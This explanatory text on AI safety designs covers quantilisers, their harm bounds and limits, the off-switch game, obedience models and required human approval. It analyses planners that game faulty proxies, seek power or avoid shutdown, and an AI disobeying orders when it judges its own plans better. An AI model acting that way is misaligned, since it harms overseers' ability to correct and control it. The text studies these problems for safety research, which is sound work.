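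*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI can remain uncertain about what a person wants even if the person makes no mistakes. Suppose a company's managers want either high profits or a large market share, and the AI thinks these are equally likely. Cutting the price is the single best action for market share, but for profits it is tied with advertising. If the managers cut the price and would choose at random between tied actions, the AI should put the chance that they want market share at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. Being more careful would not make the managers' choice more informative, but they could help by choosing actions partly to show what they want, provided the AI understood that they were doing so.

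### Quantilisers

The off-switch game and the obedience model both require a machine to judge how much it knows about human values. Jessica Taylor proposed a design that depends less on that judgment. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantiliser, chooses from the better actions that a person might ordinarily take.

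A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each ordinary action. It ranks the actions by their score on a proxy objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it copies people, and with q close to 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that people would ever take.

This limits how much harm the quantiliser can do. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, the probability that the quantiliser picks it is at most D(a)/q, because it drops some actions and multiplies the probability of the others by 1/q. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy doesn't count, with c(a) never below zero. Then

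expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

where Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of picking a. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary actions. If one ordinary plan in a million would bankrupt the kettle company, the quantiliser would pick such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. A planner that maximised the proxy might pick it every time.

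Choosing from the top 1% of plans applies about 6.6 bits of optimisation power (log2(100)), and the company gives up the extra profit it could have earned from rarer plans. If profits from ordinary plans follow the earlier bell curve, the quantiliser's plans would average £767,000, compared with £975,000 for the one-in-a-million plan. In the market where a few plans earn far more than the rest, they would average only £200,000, compared with £10 million.

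A smaller q increases both the expected profit and the possible harm. In the bell-curve market, suppose the hidden harm from an ordinary plan averages £5,000:

| q | Average profit | Most the hidden harm could average | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £500,000 | £5,000 | £495,000 |
| 0.1 | £675,000 | £50,000 | £625,000 |
| 0.01 | £767,000 | £500,000 | £267,000 |

The company should use 0.1 rather than 0.01 if it wants the best guarantee of these three. But perhaps nobody knows the £5,000 figure, since the proxy doesn't measure hidden harm.

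### How well quantilisers work

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantiliser offers the best guarantee only if the part of an action's value that the proxy misses has a limit on how good it can be, though it can be extremely bad. If it could be extremely good or extremely bad, only copying people would guarantee anything. If there is a limit on how bad it can be but not on how good, either copying people or maximising the proxy has a better guarantee than quantilising.

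Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulations with faulty proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but got its proxy reward for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised the proxy fell over. Quantilisers got better true results than the maximising agents in all three simulations. Compared with simply copying people, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two, a driving task and a pinball game. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball.

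The guarantee depends on the base distribution consisting mostly of harmless actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that quantilisers still tend to seek power under most objectives if the base distribution makes every available outcome equally likely. If 999 of 1,000 possible outcomes require the planner to avoid shutdown, the best ten will usually all be among those 999, so choosing randomly from the ten won't make the planner safe.

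Language models could supply a base distribution, since they can imitate the plans people write. As *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out, a single plan from a model of a good person would be very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Developers could ask the model to imitate an exceptionally capable person, but such a person might also be capable of more harm. Developers could also generate 100 plans and keep the one with the highest score. No plan would then be more than 100 times as likely as before, so the same limit on harm applies. However, Gao and colleagues found that answers chosen this way, called best-of-n sampling, can still get worse as n increases.

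The limit also gets weaker when a planner makes many connected decisions. Suppose two decisions are harmful only in combination, and ordinary managers would make both in one case in 100 million. If the AI quantilises each decision separately with q = 0.01, it could make both up to 10,000 times as often (100 × 100), or in one case in 10,000. Quantilising the whole plan would restore the limit of 100, but the 6.6 bits would then have to cover every decision. For a plan with 12 monthly decisions, that is only about half a bit per month. The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

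### What the models advise as the gap widens

In the off-switch game, a better planner defers less. A planner that was wrong only 1% of the time should defer only to people who were wrong less often. People would probably also find its plans harder to judge. AI advisers could help, but the evidence on human-AI teams suggests that people often don't know when to overrule a machine.

Better planning mainly improves predictions. A machine that could predict every result of moving a factory might still not know how the managers felt about laying off their staff, so it would have good reason to ask them, even if it planned much better than they did.

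In the obedience model, a wider gap increases the possible gain from disobedience, because more of people's orders will fall short of the best available action. The possible loss probably grows too. Milli and colleagues' robot had only ten actions, whereas a strong planner might search millions and find one that scores very well on every feature in its model and terribly on one the model omits. The stronger the planner, the more evidence people should require that its model is complete before they let it disobey.

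The quantiliser's limit on harm stays the same however well it plans, provided the ordinary actions stay equally safe. But a stronger planner could find more valuable plans outside the top 1% of what people would ordinarily do, so using a quantiliser would mean giving up more value. A company that used a quantiliser might lose customers to a rival that let its AI maximise profit.

People can also require an AI to ask for approval however confident it is. In the factory example, if the AI is right to be 95% confident, making it ask a manager who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the expected value by 0.5, from 9 to 8.5. If only 60% of such moves are good, asking raises the expected value by 3, from 2 to 5. The managers should therefore require approval if they think there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the AI is this overconfident.
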